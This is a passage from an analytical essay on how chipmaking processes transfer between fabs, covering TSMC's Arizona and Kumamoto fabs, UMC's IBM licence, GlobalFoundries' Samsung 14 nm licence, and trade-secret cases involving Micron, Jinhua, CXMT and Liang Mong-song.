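Gas purity is one of the first physical inputs Intel's engineers compared when matching two fabs. An engineer in Phoenix could copy every setting and every pipe from Tainan and still get different results if the gas was different. TSMC also had less direct control over the gas plant, and another company's staff had to notice the problem and respond. Buying the service from Linde changed an arrangement that had worked in Taiwan, though Linde may well know more about gases than TSMC does.

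Outside suppliers matter in Taiwan too, but most of them are close by. Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's chief operating officers, said in 2025 that the company could get anything it needed within an hour. Most of its direct suppliers of materials, equipment and services have factories on the island, and the Hsinchu Science Park alone has 189 chip companies. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs are all within three hours of each other by car.

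This closeness speeds up diagnosis as well as reducing shipping costs. When a tool drifts or a chemical arrives with an unusual impurity, the supplier's engineers can visit the fab that day, look at the wafers and compare them with what other customers are seeing. These engineers hold some of the unwritten knowledge about a process, but they don't work for TSMC and don't move when it sends its own staff abroad. A fab in Arizona can fly them in or keep more spare parts, but both cost money, and diagnosis takes longer.

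Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not yet set up in Arizona in late 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data cited by Patel and colleagues. The fab still relied heavily on materials and engineering support from Asia. More suppliers should come as TSMC builds more fabs, because a chemical plant that would lose money supplying one customer that makes 20,000 wafers a month could be profitable at several times that volume.

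Some differences between building fabs in the US and Taiwan come from permitting rather than process knowledge. Permits take about twice as long in the US as in Taiwan, which sets maximum times for some approvals. TSMC needed an air permit before it could begin its third Arizona fab, and Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025) reports that TSMC had been talking to the government about speeding up the process.

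### Kumamoto

TSMC's first fab in Japan reached volume production faster than Arizona did. In November 2021, about 18 months after announcing Arizona, the company announced a joint venture in Kumamoto with Sony as its main customer. According to TrendForce, Wei has said that volume production began there in late 2024 with good yield, though Patel and colleagues put the start in 2025. By Wei's date, Kumamoto took about three years from announcement to volume production, compared with about four and a half for Arizona.

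The comparison is unfair to Arizona because Kumamoto's chips are much easier to make. The Kumamoto fab runs 28 and 16 nm processes, which have far fewer steps than 4 nm, don't use EUV lithography and had been in production in Taiwan for about a decade. Japan also has many suppliers of chipmaking tools and materials. The simpler processes, the stronger local industry or Arizona's labour troubles could explain the difference.

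A second fab in Kumamoto should allow a fairer comparison. TSMC had started building it by October 2025 and now plans to make 3 nm chips there from 2028, about a year after its second Arizona fab starts using the same process.

### Chang's criticism and the later results

Chang had doubted the American plans from the start. In an April podcast interview with the Brookings Institution, he called the effort to expand chip manufacturing in the United States "a very expensive exercise in futility". He thought the country was still strong in chip design but lacked manufacturing talent (Taipei Times, 2022). He also said that high unit costs would make American fabs uncompetitive with factories like TSMC's, even with tens of billions of dollars in subsidies.

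Morris Chang's argument was about people and money. He had no reason to doubt that TSMC could make a process work in America, since WaferTech had been running for more than 20 years. At the tool ceremony in December 2022, he said the company was far better prepared than it had been in the 1990s. Arizona's yields are therefore little test of his main point, though they are evidence against the idea that American staff could not run a leading-edge process.

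The evidence on talent is mixed. The trouble installing tools supports Chang's view, but TSMC eventually solved it, and by 2026 the company had more than 3,500 employees in Arizona. It relied partly on people brought from Taiwan, which gets harder as the site grows. Wei says the expansion should create 18,000 jobs at TSMC, about five times its present workforce there. If most of these are to go to Americans, the company will need the large supply of technicians and engineers that Chang thought the country could not provide.

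He was right about costs. In October 2026 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said overseas fabs were still more expensive to run. Huang expected them to lower the company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more American fabs started up.

A two-point reduction in TSMC's average margin implies a much larger gap between its overseas and Taiwanese fabs, because the overseas fabs contribute only a small part of its sales. If they bring in 10% of revenue, their margin has to be about 20 points below Taiwan's. If they bring in 5%, the gap has to be about 40 points. A 20-point gap would be close to WaferTech's result. These figures include Japan, and startup costs make the gap wider than it will be once the new fabs are full.

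Chang seems to have been wrong to call the effort futile. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so even a fab with a margin 40 points lower would cover its manufacturing costs. Chen reports that the first Arizona fab is contributing to profits. Government support has helped, with a planned $6.6 billion in grants, up to $5 billion in loans and a 25% tax credit for the first three fabs. A shortage of advanced chips has also helped, because it makes customers willing to buy whatever TSMC can produce.

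A fall in demand would test Chang's argument more severely, because TSMC would have to choose which fabs to leave partly idle while its American wafers still cost more than its others.

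## Licensed processes at UMC and GlobalFoundries

TSMC owns its Arizona fabs, so it could send them any recipe or engineer it liked. A company that licenses a process gets only what the contract covers, and it usually already has fabs with tools that its engineers chose for earlier processes. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, joined IBM in 2000 to develop a new process and fell about a year behind its plan. GlobalFoundries licensed a process from Samsung in 2014 and was making chips on it not long after Samsung, but stopped pursuing leading-edge processes in 2018.

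### What IBM shared with UMC

Until the late 1990s most chips had aluminium wires insulated with silicon dioxide. As the wires got thinner and closer together, they began to limit chip speed. The delay along a wire is roughly proportional to its resistance times its capacitance. Copper has about 37% less resistance than aluminium. Capacitance is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant, k, which is about 4 for silicon dioxide and 2.7 for SiLK, a polymer from Dow Chemical. For wires of the same shape, changing both materials would cut the delay by more than half (0.63 × 0.68 is about 0.43).

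In January 2000 IBM, UMC and the German chipmaker Infineon agreed to develop 0.13 and 0.10 micron processes with copper wiring. UMC (2000) announced that engineers from all three companies would work as one team at IBM's research centre in Fishkill, New York, and that each company could then install the processes in its own fabs. The agreement was to run through 2003.

Diefendorff (2000) reported in *IBM, Infineon, UMC Gang Up on 0.13* that the partners would split the costs evenly. Unnamed sources thought UMC might have paid as much as $250 million to join. IBM gave its partners access to its copper wiring, its method of putting DRAM on a logic chip, and some of its mask and design technology. It withheld silicon on insulator and silicon-germanium, which it considered its most valuable technologies. IBM also stood to gain if more companies designed chips to its rules.

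Morris Chang said IBM had offered TSMC the same deal first. He said TSMC refused because the price was too high, the deal would not have sped up its own 0.13 micron process, and it wanted control of its technology. IBM denied seriously considering TSMC.

UMC was therefore buying into an unfinished process. IBM had worked on copper for more than ten years, but no development fab was running the complete 0.13 micron process at good yields, so UMC had none to copy.

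UMC also seems to have supplied a minority of the team. *A 0.13µm CMOS Platform with Cu/Low-k Interconnects*, a conference abstract by Schiml, Biesemans and colleagues, describes the joint process, which used SiLK and up to eight levels of copper. Of its 35 authors, 18 worked for Infineon, 12 for IBM and five for UMC. An author list is only a rough guide to who did the work, but this one suggests that few UMC engineers had first-hand experience to take back to Taiwan.

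### How late UMC was

The project started well. In May 2000 UMC announced working 0.13 micron memory chips (UMC 2000). In November UMC and its partners said that IBM's American plants, Infineon's European lines and UMC's Taiwanese fabs had all begun initial production (UMC 2000). UMC told the Taipei Times (2000) that more than 16 additional customers would start initial production in the first half of 2001.

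Diefendorff reported a plan to ramp up production during 2001, but UMC's *Form 20-F* (2003), its annual report to American regulators, dates volume production to 2002.

| Stage | Plan in early 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early production | End of 2000 | November 2000 |
| Volume production | During 2001 | During 2002 |
| High-volume shipments | 2002 | Just over 5% of revenue expected for the last quarter of 2002, and nearly 10% for the third quarter of 2003 |

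The delay was about a year, give or take several months, since the plan and the annual report give only the year. UMC also missed a later forecast. In its earnings call for the third quarter of 2002, UMC (2002) predicted that 0.13 micron chips would bring in at least 15% of revenue in 2003. It partly blamed the 2003 SARS epidemic for customers cutting their orders.

Weak demand may also account for some of the earlier delay. After the technology bust of 2000, UMC's capacity utilization fell from 100% to 47% in 2001, and customers with unsold chips had little reason to hurry onto a new process. But TSMC faced the same slump. In 2003 it got 17% of its revenue from 0.13 micron, according to *TSMC to Start 90nm with Copper, Low-k This Year* (2003), and it was more than twice UMC's size.

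### The insulator that passed its tests

Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran TSMC's research and development from 1997, blamed UMC's trouble on the insulator. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), he traced TSMC's luckier choice to a bad experience one generation earlier.

TSMC had tried an insulator called HSQ at 0.18 micron. Engineers dissolve HSQ in a solvent, spin it onto the wafer and bake off the solvent, which is cheaper than depositing a film from gas and leaves a flatter surface. HSQ passed all of TSMC's reliability tests, but chips began to fail in production. TSMC's engineers worked through Christmas and both New Years to put the old insulator back. Chiang later learned that Texas Instruments had made the same mistake with HSQ. He thought the film shrank differently from ordinary glass as it baked, which put stress on the wiring, but said he couldn't explain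 the failures further.

A material can easily pass its tests and still fail in production. A common reliability test takes 77 chips from each of three lots, or 231 in all. If one chip in 1,000 has a fault that will make it fail early, the test will find no failures 79% of the time (0.999^231). If the factory then ships a million chips, about 1,000 will fail in customers' products. The test lots also come from a few carefully watched weeks, so they include little of the variation of a busy fab.

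SiLK was another spin-on material. Chiang said that IBM's group found a reliability problem with it late, after TSMC had chosen Black Diamond, a carbon-doped glass that Applied Materials' tools deposit from gas. He did not describe the fault, but Dow's figures suggest a possible cause. Frye (2002), in slides about SiLK, gives its thermal expansion as 62 parts per million per degree and warns, "This does not look like Oxide!" If a chip warms by 100°C, SiLK would expand freely by about 0.6% and copper by less than 0.2%. The insulator therefore pulls on the small copper plugs that join one level of wiring to the next, and repeated heating and cooling can crack them.

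Chiang worked for UMC's competitor, TSMC, and his later account is simpler than what he said at the time. In 2022 he said that after HSQ he "wouldn't touch spin-on again". But in April 2000, according to an EE Times article carried by Design & Reuse, he had narrowed about 50 low-k materials to three, two of which were spin-on, including SiLK. He said then that none was mature and that "some of them peel off, others crack". TSMC (2001) did not announce that it had picked Black Diamond until January 2001.

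The same article shows that TSMC's standard 0.13 micron process would combine copper with fluorinated glass, a slightly improved version of the old insulator. Only a high-performance version, for products such as graphics chips, would use a low-k material, so TSMC could sell 0.13 micron chips even if its new insulator failed. Layers in chips made with the new insulator, Black Diamond, did peel apart during packaging, and TSMC had to work with two packaging companies to fix the problem.

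Evidence from outside TSMC mostly supports Chiang on SiLK. Silicon Semiconductor's *IBM To Use CVD Low-k At 90nm* reported that IBM itself would switch to a gas-deposited insulator for the next generation. Dow said this delayed SiLK's first potential high-volume use at IBM until 65 nm, which implies that IBM had never used much of it at 0.13 micron. However, the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan records that IBM began selling a 0.13 micron chip with a polymer insulator in 2000, and that Fujitsu followed in 2001. These accounts are compatible if IBM sold few such chips, but the museum's dates cast doubt on Chiang's belief that TSMC was the first company to ship copper with a low-k insulator.

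### A bad transfer or an unready process?

In July 2003 Peter Chang, UMC's vice chairman, told investors that the partners had held "different opinions" and that UMC had been doing development work at two sites at once, which he said had taken a lot of money and time. UMC's explanation did not mention SiLK. In the call for that quarter, UMC (2003) said it had since caught up, with a recent breakthrough in defect density, and would develop its 90 nm and later processes mainly in its own laboratories.

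The agreement with IBM had ended a year earlier, on 30 June 2002, about 18 months early. UMC described the ending to investors as the completion of the 0.13 micron project, and elsewhere as part of a plan to rely less on partners.

Intel judged such cases by whether a fault appeared at both sites. IBM had more experience with the SiLK insulator than any other chipmaker and still gave it up for the next generation, so the insulator was probably a fault in the process itself, and even a perfect transfer would have carried it to Taiwan.

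Duplicating work at two sites is a different problem from the unready insulator, and closer to what happened to Intel at 1 micron. If engineers in New York and Taiwan are both altering an unfinished process, each group has to find out what the other has changed before it can use the other's results. UMC seems to have had both problems. The insulator was probably the larger one, though it is hard to be sure because UMC has not published separate yields for the two insulators. By 2003 UMC, like TSMC, was offering customers both fluorinated glass and a low-k option.

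TSMC may also have been learning faster. Chiang estimated that a new generation took about six learning cycles, and said his research engineers worked in three shifts to keep development wafers moving all night. He admitted that the night shift was less productive and that his claim of a threefold advantage was exaggerated. But even a modest advantage adds up, since a company that takes three months per cycle instead of four finishes six cycles half a year sooner.

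UMC did recover, and in March 2003 it reported that its customer Xilinx had 0.13 micron chips in production with "excellent yields" (UMC, 2003). UMC made these chips on 300 mm wafers, although it had planned to start the process on 200 mm ones. Intel had found it unwise to change wafer size during a transfer, but UMC said its yields were better on the larger wafers.

UMC turned to IBM again ten years later, joining its alliance in 2013 to develop a 10 nm process (UMC, 2013), but UMC never brought one to market.

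### GlobalFoundries and Samsung's 14 nm

GlobalFoundries began in 2009, when AMD spun off its factories with investment from Abu Dhabi. It announced its own 14 nm process in 2012 but dropped it in April 2014 and licensed Samsung's instead. GlobalFoundries (2014) said customers would be able to have the same chips made at Samsung's fabs in Korea and Texas and at its own fab in Saratoga County, New York.

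According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Samsung and GlobalFoundries unite to broaden 14nm FinFET technology*, the licence was exclusive and would last several years. Neither company published the fee. Customers could start designing immediately with models and rules drawn from Samsung's test chips, and the companies promised mass production by the end of 2014.

Samsung had not yet put the process into volume production either, but it had limited how much was new. The FinFET transistors, in which the gate wraps around a thin upright fin of silicon, were a big change, but the wiring above them came from Samsung's 20 nm generation. At UMC, the wiring metal and the insulator around it had changed at the same time, much as Intel introduced cobalt and quadruple patterning together in its troubled 10 nm wiring.

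Samsung and GlobalFoundries called their method of matching fabs "copy-smart". According to *Samsung and GlobalFoundries announce 14nm collaboration*, it covered materials, recipes, tools and the way the steps fit together, and both companies would regularly make the same test chips to check that their processes still matched. At least in public, they required less than Intel did. Test chips show whether two fabs get the same result, but Intel had learned not to trust matching results if the inputs differed. Copying every pipe would have been impractical because the New York fab was already running older processes.

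GlobalFoundries also had more practice at matching another company's process than most licensees. It had worked for years with Samsung and IBM in an alliance that developed processes jointly, and had matched an earlier generation to Samsung's. The partners then let their processes diverge, because customers cared more about having a process adapted to their needs than about being able to move designs between companies. The 14 nm licence reversed that divergence. Much less is publicly known about the people involved, including how many engineers Samsung sent to New York and how long they stayed.

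### How well the 14 nm transfer went

Samsung's first 14 nm phone processor went on sale in April 2015 in the Galaxy S6. According to DV Hardware's *Globalfoundries ramps up 14nm production*, Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that owned GlobalFoundries, reported without giving volumes that the New York fab had begun ramping up production for customers.

The first large test was AMD's Polaris graphics chips, which went on sale in June 2016, 26 months after the licence. They used a second, faster version of the process, which Samsung had put into mass production that January. A wafer spends roughly three months in the fab, and the chips then have to be packaged and tested. GlobalFoundries must therefore have started the wafers by about March, so it was at most a few months behind Samsung.

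Yield figures are scarce. In 2017 an unconfirmed press report put the yield of AMD's Ryzen processor, which GlobalFoundries made on the same process, at more than 80%. The chip had an area of about 2.1 square centimetres, so by the Poisson formula this means a defect density of about 0.1 per square centimetre, which would be very good. But the report may have counted every chip AMD could sell, including those with a few faulty cores, which AMD sold as cheaper models. The share without any defects could therefore have been lower.

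GlobalFoundries could also improve the process it had licensed. In April 2018 AMD began selling processors made on GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, a refinement of the 14 nm one. Refining a process takes much less work than developing a new generation, but it requires engineers who understand why the recipe works and what they can safely change.

### Why it stopped at 7 nm

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries put its 7 nm process on hold indefinitely and cut about 5% of its staff. It had designed the process itself instead of licensing one from Samsung again. AMD, its biggest customer for advanced chips, moved all its 7 nm products to TSMC.

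GlobalFoundries said the decision was financial, which is plausible given its revenue. Chiang estimated in 2022 that developing a leading-edge process requires a budget of at least $2 billion, and that a company needs about $40 billion in revenue to afford it. That budget would be 5% of such a company's revenue, but a third of GlobalFoundries' 2018 sales of about $6 billion.

A small advanced fab also costs more per wafer. Chiang explained that a 16 nm line needs about 300 tools, which run at very different speeds. Some can process 300 wafers an hour, but one that grows crystal layers can process only three. A fab with one of each tool is therefore limited to three wafers an hour, and its fastest tools are idle about 99% of the time. Adding more of the slow tools reduces this idle time, but the cost per wafer keeps falling steeply until the fab processes 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month. Chiang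 thought a competitive fab needed at least 30,000. He added that small buyers pay at least 15% more for the same tools.

GlobalFoundries never took its 7 nm process to volume production, so nobody knows whether it would have worked or what its yields would have been. IBM, which had been counting on the company for advanced chips, later sued it for abandoning the work, and the two settled in early 2025.

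It is also unclear how much the licence had prepared GlobalFoundries to develop 7 nm. Its engineers had learned to run FinFETs at high volume, and the 12 nm process shows that they could build on that knowledge. But in 2015 GlobalFoundries had also taken over IBM's chip business, which brought in many experienced process developers. A company with only the licence would have had a harder time, because it would have known which settings worked at 14 nm but not all the alternatives that Samsung had tried and rejected. Those failures are some of the most useful things to know when designing the next process.

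GlobalFoundries was also retreating from Chengdu, in western China, where it had announced a large fab with the city government in 2017. The fab was to start with old 180 and 130 nm processes from Singapore, then make chips on 22FDX, a low-power 22 nm process from the company's Dresden fab. The partners cancelled the first stage in October 2018, and GlobalFoundries closed the site in 2020 without having produced any chips. The project seems to have failed for commercial reasons. The processes already worked elsewhere, and the project never got far enough for a transfer to go wrong, but GlobalFoundries was short of money and had not found enough demand for 22FDX to fill a second fab.

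### Why one licence worked better than the other

By 2000, UMC had been among the first foundries to offer 0.25, 0.18 and 0.15 micron processes, so a lack of general experience can't explain its delay. GlobalFoundries had more relevant experience, since it had already matched a process to Samsung's and knew where the two companies' practices differed.

The state of the licensed process probably mattered most. Samsung's process was new, but it had no known fatal weakness and kept wiring from an earlier generation. IBM's process depended on an insulator that IBM later dropped. UMC's engineers would have had to replace that insulator even if they had matched every tool in Fishkill.

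It is harder to judge how closely the companies' tools matched. Samsung and GlobalFoundries agreed to match theirs and kept checking the results with test chips. IBM, Infineon and UMC each put the process into their own fabs, and their announcements emphasized common design rules more than common equipment. But chipmakers at the same process generation buy many of the same machines, so UMC's tools may have been closer to IBM's than this suggests.

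The licensor's help was more useful when the licensor also needed the process. Samsung was making millions of its own chips at 14 nm, so it had a strong reason to find and fix faults, and the agreement to keep the fabs matched gave GlobalFoundries a claim to those fixes. IBM made far fewer chips than a big foundry, and its agreement with UMC ended the year UMC reached volume production.

Even a committed licensor can do less than an owner to fix a struggling fab. Chiang recalled that around 1999 the WaferTech fab was performing far worse than TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which suggests that the process had problems that were not apparent from its early shipments. A TSMC vice president told 20 people, including a new fab manager and people from every department, to be ready to leave for America in three weeks. They stayed for two years and, by Chiang's account, fixed the fab. UMC could not have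 given such an order to IBM's engineers, and only a few of UMC's own engineers had worked in Fishkill.

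## Stolen documents and hired engineers

Unlike a licensee, a company that steals a process can't ask the owner what a setting is for and can ask only the people it has hired. Theft therefore comes closest to testing how useful a recipe is on its own, although in the best-documented cases experienced engineers came with the documents. Most of the evidence comes from criminal trials, where prosecutors have reason to play up the documents' value and defendants have reason to play it down.

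### Micron's files at UMC

In 2016 UMC agreed to develop a DRAM process for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-owned Chinese memory maker. UMC made logic chips, not DRAM, so it needed people with DRAM experience. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* gives the facts UMC later admitted. UMC hired Stephen Chen from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the largest American memory maker, and had him lead the talks with Jinhua. Chen hired J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang from the same subsidiary, and they brought confidential files with them. When UMC's IT department found Micron material on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops that stayed off the company network so employees could keep using the files unnoticed.

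American prosecutors alleged in 2018 that Wang had downloaded more than 900 files before leaving Micron. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to a single count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret and agreed to pay $60 million, and the government dropped the original indictment, which included conspiracy to commit economic espionage. In its summary, the Justice Department described only one specific use of the files: Wang used one of them to adjust UMC's design rules for the memory.

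Design rules are the minimum widths and spacings that a chip layout must respect for the fab to print it reliably. A chipmaker finds them partly by running test wafers with lines closer and closer together until some of them touch. A newcomer with another company's rules knows roughly where the limits lie and can skip some of those wafers, but not all, because the limits depend on the other company's scanners and etching tools. UMC also seems to have already had its own rules, since Wang adjusted them instead of replacing them.

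A Taiwanese court had convicted three UMC employees earlier in 2020. According to Wccftech's *Micron (NASDAQ: MU) Finds Vindication*, it sentenced them to 4.5 to 6.5 years in prison and fined UMC NT$100 million. An appeal court greatly reduced the penalties in 2022, after UMC settled with Micron.

Jinhua, the alleged beneficiary, was acquitted at trial in San Francisco. Judge Maxine Chesney, sitting without a jury, concluded that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets*. She gave her decision orally, the Daily Journal reported in *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). The acquittal doesn't show that Jinhua's process was free of Micron's information, but the only proven use of the files was a small one at UMC.

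### When the suppliers' engineers left

Jinhua's factory doesn't show how useful the files were, because it lost its suppliers before it reached volume production. In 2018 the US government barred Jinhua from buying American components, software or technology, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. The Commerce Department said at the time that Jinhua was close to completing substantial production capacity. The tools in the factory may or may not have been able to make working memory chips, and no reliable yield figures have become public.

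The ban cut off the supply of machines and also led engineers from American toolmakers to leave the site within days. These engineers install a tool, calibrate it and run test wafers until it meets its specification. Later they repair it with diagnostic software and spare parts that the toolmaker controls. Some also bring experience from other customers, as do the suppliers' engineers who visit TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. Even a complete set of Micron's documents would not have included that experience.

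A fab that has run for years can probably manage without them for a while, because its own technicians have worked beside them. A fab that is still installing its tools is much worse off, because a wafer can't skip a step. If 290 of its 300 tools work but one of the other ten is the only furnace for a particular oxide, no wafer can be finished.

UMC suspended its work for Jinhua at about the same time, so the fab also lost its development partner. Even a fab with an excellent process would have stalled in these circumstances. Tools and the people who service them became scarce only because a government made them scarce. The time Micron's files saved is unknown and may have been small, since Jinhua had spent most of its short life building and equipping a factory, which the files could do little to speed up.

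### The notes that went to CXMT

CXMT, a memory maker founded in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016, got much further and is now the fourth-largest DRAM producer in the world. South Korean prosecutors say it used Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process. *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025) reports that Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won on that process before starting production in February 2016.

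The case centres on Samsung's process recipe plan, which lists the steps in order with the tool and conditions for each. Investigators found that a Samsung engineer named Park copied the plan by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, before leaving for CXMT (채, 2026, *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). Park had worked on how the steps of the 18 nm process fit together. He is now a fugitive in China. Some other reports say Jeon, a former colleague, copied the plan, but Jeon's job at Samsung was estimating the cost of factory equipment.

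Prosecutors put the number of steps at around 600, so each of the twelve pages of notes would hold about 50, or roughly one line per step. A line has room for the step's name, the tool and one or two main settings, whereas a full etching recipe can run to dozens of values. Yet prosecutors described the notes as detailed recipes covering equipment, sequence and ways to improve yield, according to *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*, a Reuters report from December 2025. CXMT may also have had other documents. In 2022, investigators searching a server in a different case found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's plan.

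The courts have so far confirmed only part of the prosecutors' account. In April 2026 a Seoul court found that Jeon had conspired with others and had used Samsung's technology knowing that it was leaked, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. In October the Seoul High Court cut this to five, because Jeon had gathered information on equipment without working directly on development, and because he was testifying in related trials (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). Kim, CXMT's first head of development, received six years on appeal, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back for separate rulings on whether he had acquired the secrets, used them and passed them on.

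Prosecutors announced charges against ten people in December 2025. Most defendants other than Jeon say they didn't know the plan was stolen. They say former Samsung engineers developed CXMT's process by pooling their experience and memories.

### Could the engineers have remembered it?

According to prosecutors, CXMT began with what its recruits remembered, but that wasn't enough. In *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung*, Dexter (2026) relays their claim that CXMT had no production plan with specific suppliers and tool models until the documents arrived. At Jeon's appeal, prosecutors said that CXMT's first plan had 536 steps and grew to 615 after the company hired a specialist in ion implanters. 채 credits the improvement to Park's arrival, but it is unclear whether Park and the specialist are the same person.

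If the 615-step plan was right, the earlier one was missing at least 79 steps, or about 13%. A process with that many gaps might produce no working chips. Jeon also testified that the first plan was poor and that the order of the steps hardly changed after Park joined. This is fairly strong evidence for the prosecution. Engineers who write a process from memory should expect to revise it heavily once they see results from wafers, so a plan that needs little revision has probably worked somewhere before.

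The comparison is less clear than it sounds, however. Prosecutors say CXMT first tried to rely on its recruits' memories in August 2016, and Park copied the notes in September. According to Jeon's testimony in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, CXMT had no research facilities when it was founded. A wafer also takes months to finish, so the engineers can't have tested the first plan on their own wafers and seen it fail. With a working fab and a few years, they might have found the missing steps themselves.

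At his first trial, Jeon said engineers could reconstruct the plan from memory, but on appeal he said they couldn't. Each answer suited his defence at the time. He also said he was "100%" certain that the plan was Samsung's, though he said he knew nothing about 18 nm technology. He was certain because CXMT had ordered all the equipment for its target capacity at once in 2018, for about 1.5 trillion won, and he thought no company would do that without a plan that was sure to succeed.

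A company with a lot of state money might have taken the gamble anyway. But Jeon had spent decades estimating the cost of factories, and his reasoning shows that a process recipe plan can also serve as a shopping list for equipment. A newcomer who knows which model of tool performs each step doesn't have to buy several to compare, and can order the ones with long delivery times early.

### Adapting the process to CXMT's tools

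Even with Samsung's plan, CXMT had to make the steps work on its own equipment. Prosecutors said that its engineers adjusted the leaked data and checked it on CXMT's tools. Shaik reports that a later development team adapted the process to Chinese-made tools between 2018 and 2023. Shaik's account implies much more work, because an etching chamber from a different manufacturer has its own gas flows and electrode, so Samsung's settings may be only a starting point.

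Intel would have refused to change so many tools during a transfer. Intel could also compare wafers from the two fabs when something went wrong, while CXMT had no access to Samsung's wafers. If a film came out with the right thickness but the wrong electrical properties, engineers in Hefei could look at the notes but couldn't measure Samsung's furnace.

Experienced people were the best substitute, and CXMT paid a premium for them. Early recruits were offered at least double their old pay after tax. Prosecutors say members of the later team each received 1.5 to 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times what Samsung paid. The notes were presumably not enough, since CXMT kept paying for Samsung engineers for years.

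CXMT also had a legal source of documents. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's basic memory cell to Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT executives once said they had obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and in 2019 the company licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led development at Qimonda and could explain which of its design choices to keep.

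Wang and colleagues think that people like Kuesters mattered more than the documents. That is plausible, since Qimonda's process had stopped developing in 2009 and someone had to work out how to shrink it. But they give little weight to the alleged twelve pages of Samsung notes, which may have explained much of how to do this. Because the notes covered a process that already worked at 18 nm, they could have been more useful than Qimonda's terabytes of documents on a 46 nm process.

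### How much time CXMT saved

Prosecutors say CXMT's managers expected to save a great deal through an alleged plan from August 2016 called Project Hefei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM tech*, the plan was to get Samsung's process recipe plan by September, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and be making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. No court has yet ruled on whether the prosecutors' account of the plan is correct.

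The schedule left ten months for development, enough for about three learning cycles at three to four months each. TSMC's Shang-Yi Chiang thought a new generation needed twice that many, and CXMT would have had to build a fab first. Whoever wrote the schedule must have assumed that the recipe would work almost immediately.

Prosecutors date CXMT's volume production at 18 nm to 2023, nearly seven years after Park copied the notes and about five years later than planned. But in 2019 CXMT had already announced memory chips made on a 19 nm process. If that process also drew on Samsung's plan, the first useful results came after three years.

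Samsung took five years to develop 18 nm, but it started with decades of experience and a working previous generation. CXMT started with neither, so even seven years may be much less than it would have needed without help. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from the notes, because no similar company tried without them.

The acquired knowledge also didn't bring CXMT's costs close to Samsung's. In 2023 its gross margin was −113%, meaning its chips cost more than twice as much to make as they sold for. Memory prices were very low that year, so poor yields don't explain the whole loss. But Wang and colleagues estimate that in early 2026, when prices were high and CXMT was very profitable, its cost per bit of DDR5 memory was still more than 30% above that of its three larger rivals.

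Jinhua is the closest comparison to CXMT. Both companies set out in 2016 to make DRAM in China with hired engineers and, allegedly, another company's documents. CXMT kept access to foreign toolmakers during its startup years, while Jinhua lost it. CXMT had other advantages, including Qimonda's papers and a city government that funded about 80% of its first phase. Still, the contrast suggests that stolen knowledge is of little use to a fab that can't get its tools installed and repaired.

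### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

The knowledge Liang Mong-song carried from TSMC to Samsung was mostly in his head. He had studied at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, one of the inventors of the FinFET, and worked on process development at TSMC for about 17 years. He left in early 2009, taught at a Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in July 2011, soon after his two-year non-compete agreement ran out.

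TSMC sued, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred Liang from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year. The order was unusual because the non-compete agreement had already expired. The case was civil, so Liang was not convicted of theft, and the order didn't establish how much TSMC knowledge Samsung had used. TSMC had submitted an expert comparison that found Samsung's transistors had become more like TSMC's over several generations. Liang could have caused this, but chipmakers' transistors can also become similar because they buy the same tools and cut open one another's chips to study them.

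Samsung did get faster. It put its 14 nm FinFET process, the one GlobalFoundries licensed, into production a few months before TSMC's equivalent and about three and a half years after Liang formally arrived. He reportedly urged Samsung to concentrate on 14 nm instead of working further on 20 nm. If so, his main contribution may have been knowing which process to pursue, which recipes rarely show. But Samsung already had thousands of process engineers and its own FinFET research, so it might have developed the process without him, perhaps somewhat later.

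In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC was making 28 nm chips with difficulty, although it had hired many people from TSMC in its early years and had twice settled lawsuits over TSMC's trade secrets. Whatever it learned that way had not kept it near the leading edge, because documents about one generation of chips become less useful with each new generation.

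SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, about two years after Liang joined. The Chinese press credited him with raising the yield of the 14 nm process from 3% to 95% in 298 days. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, this corresponds under the Poisson formula to a fall in defect density from 3.5 to 0.05 per square centimetre, a factor of almost 70. Each wafer took about 12 weeks to process, so the engineers could have seen the results of only three or four successive rounds of finished wafers in that time.

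Such a rapid rise is possible if a few gross faults were ruining nearly every chip and somebody recognised them. An engineer who had already developed FinFETs for Samsung should be very good at diagnosing such faults. The 95% could also have come from a small test chip, which would help explain why volume production took so much longer.

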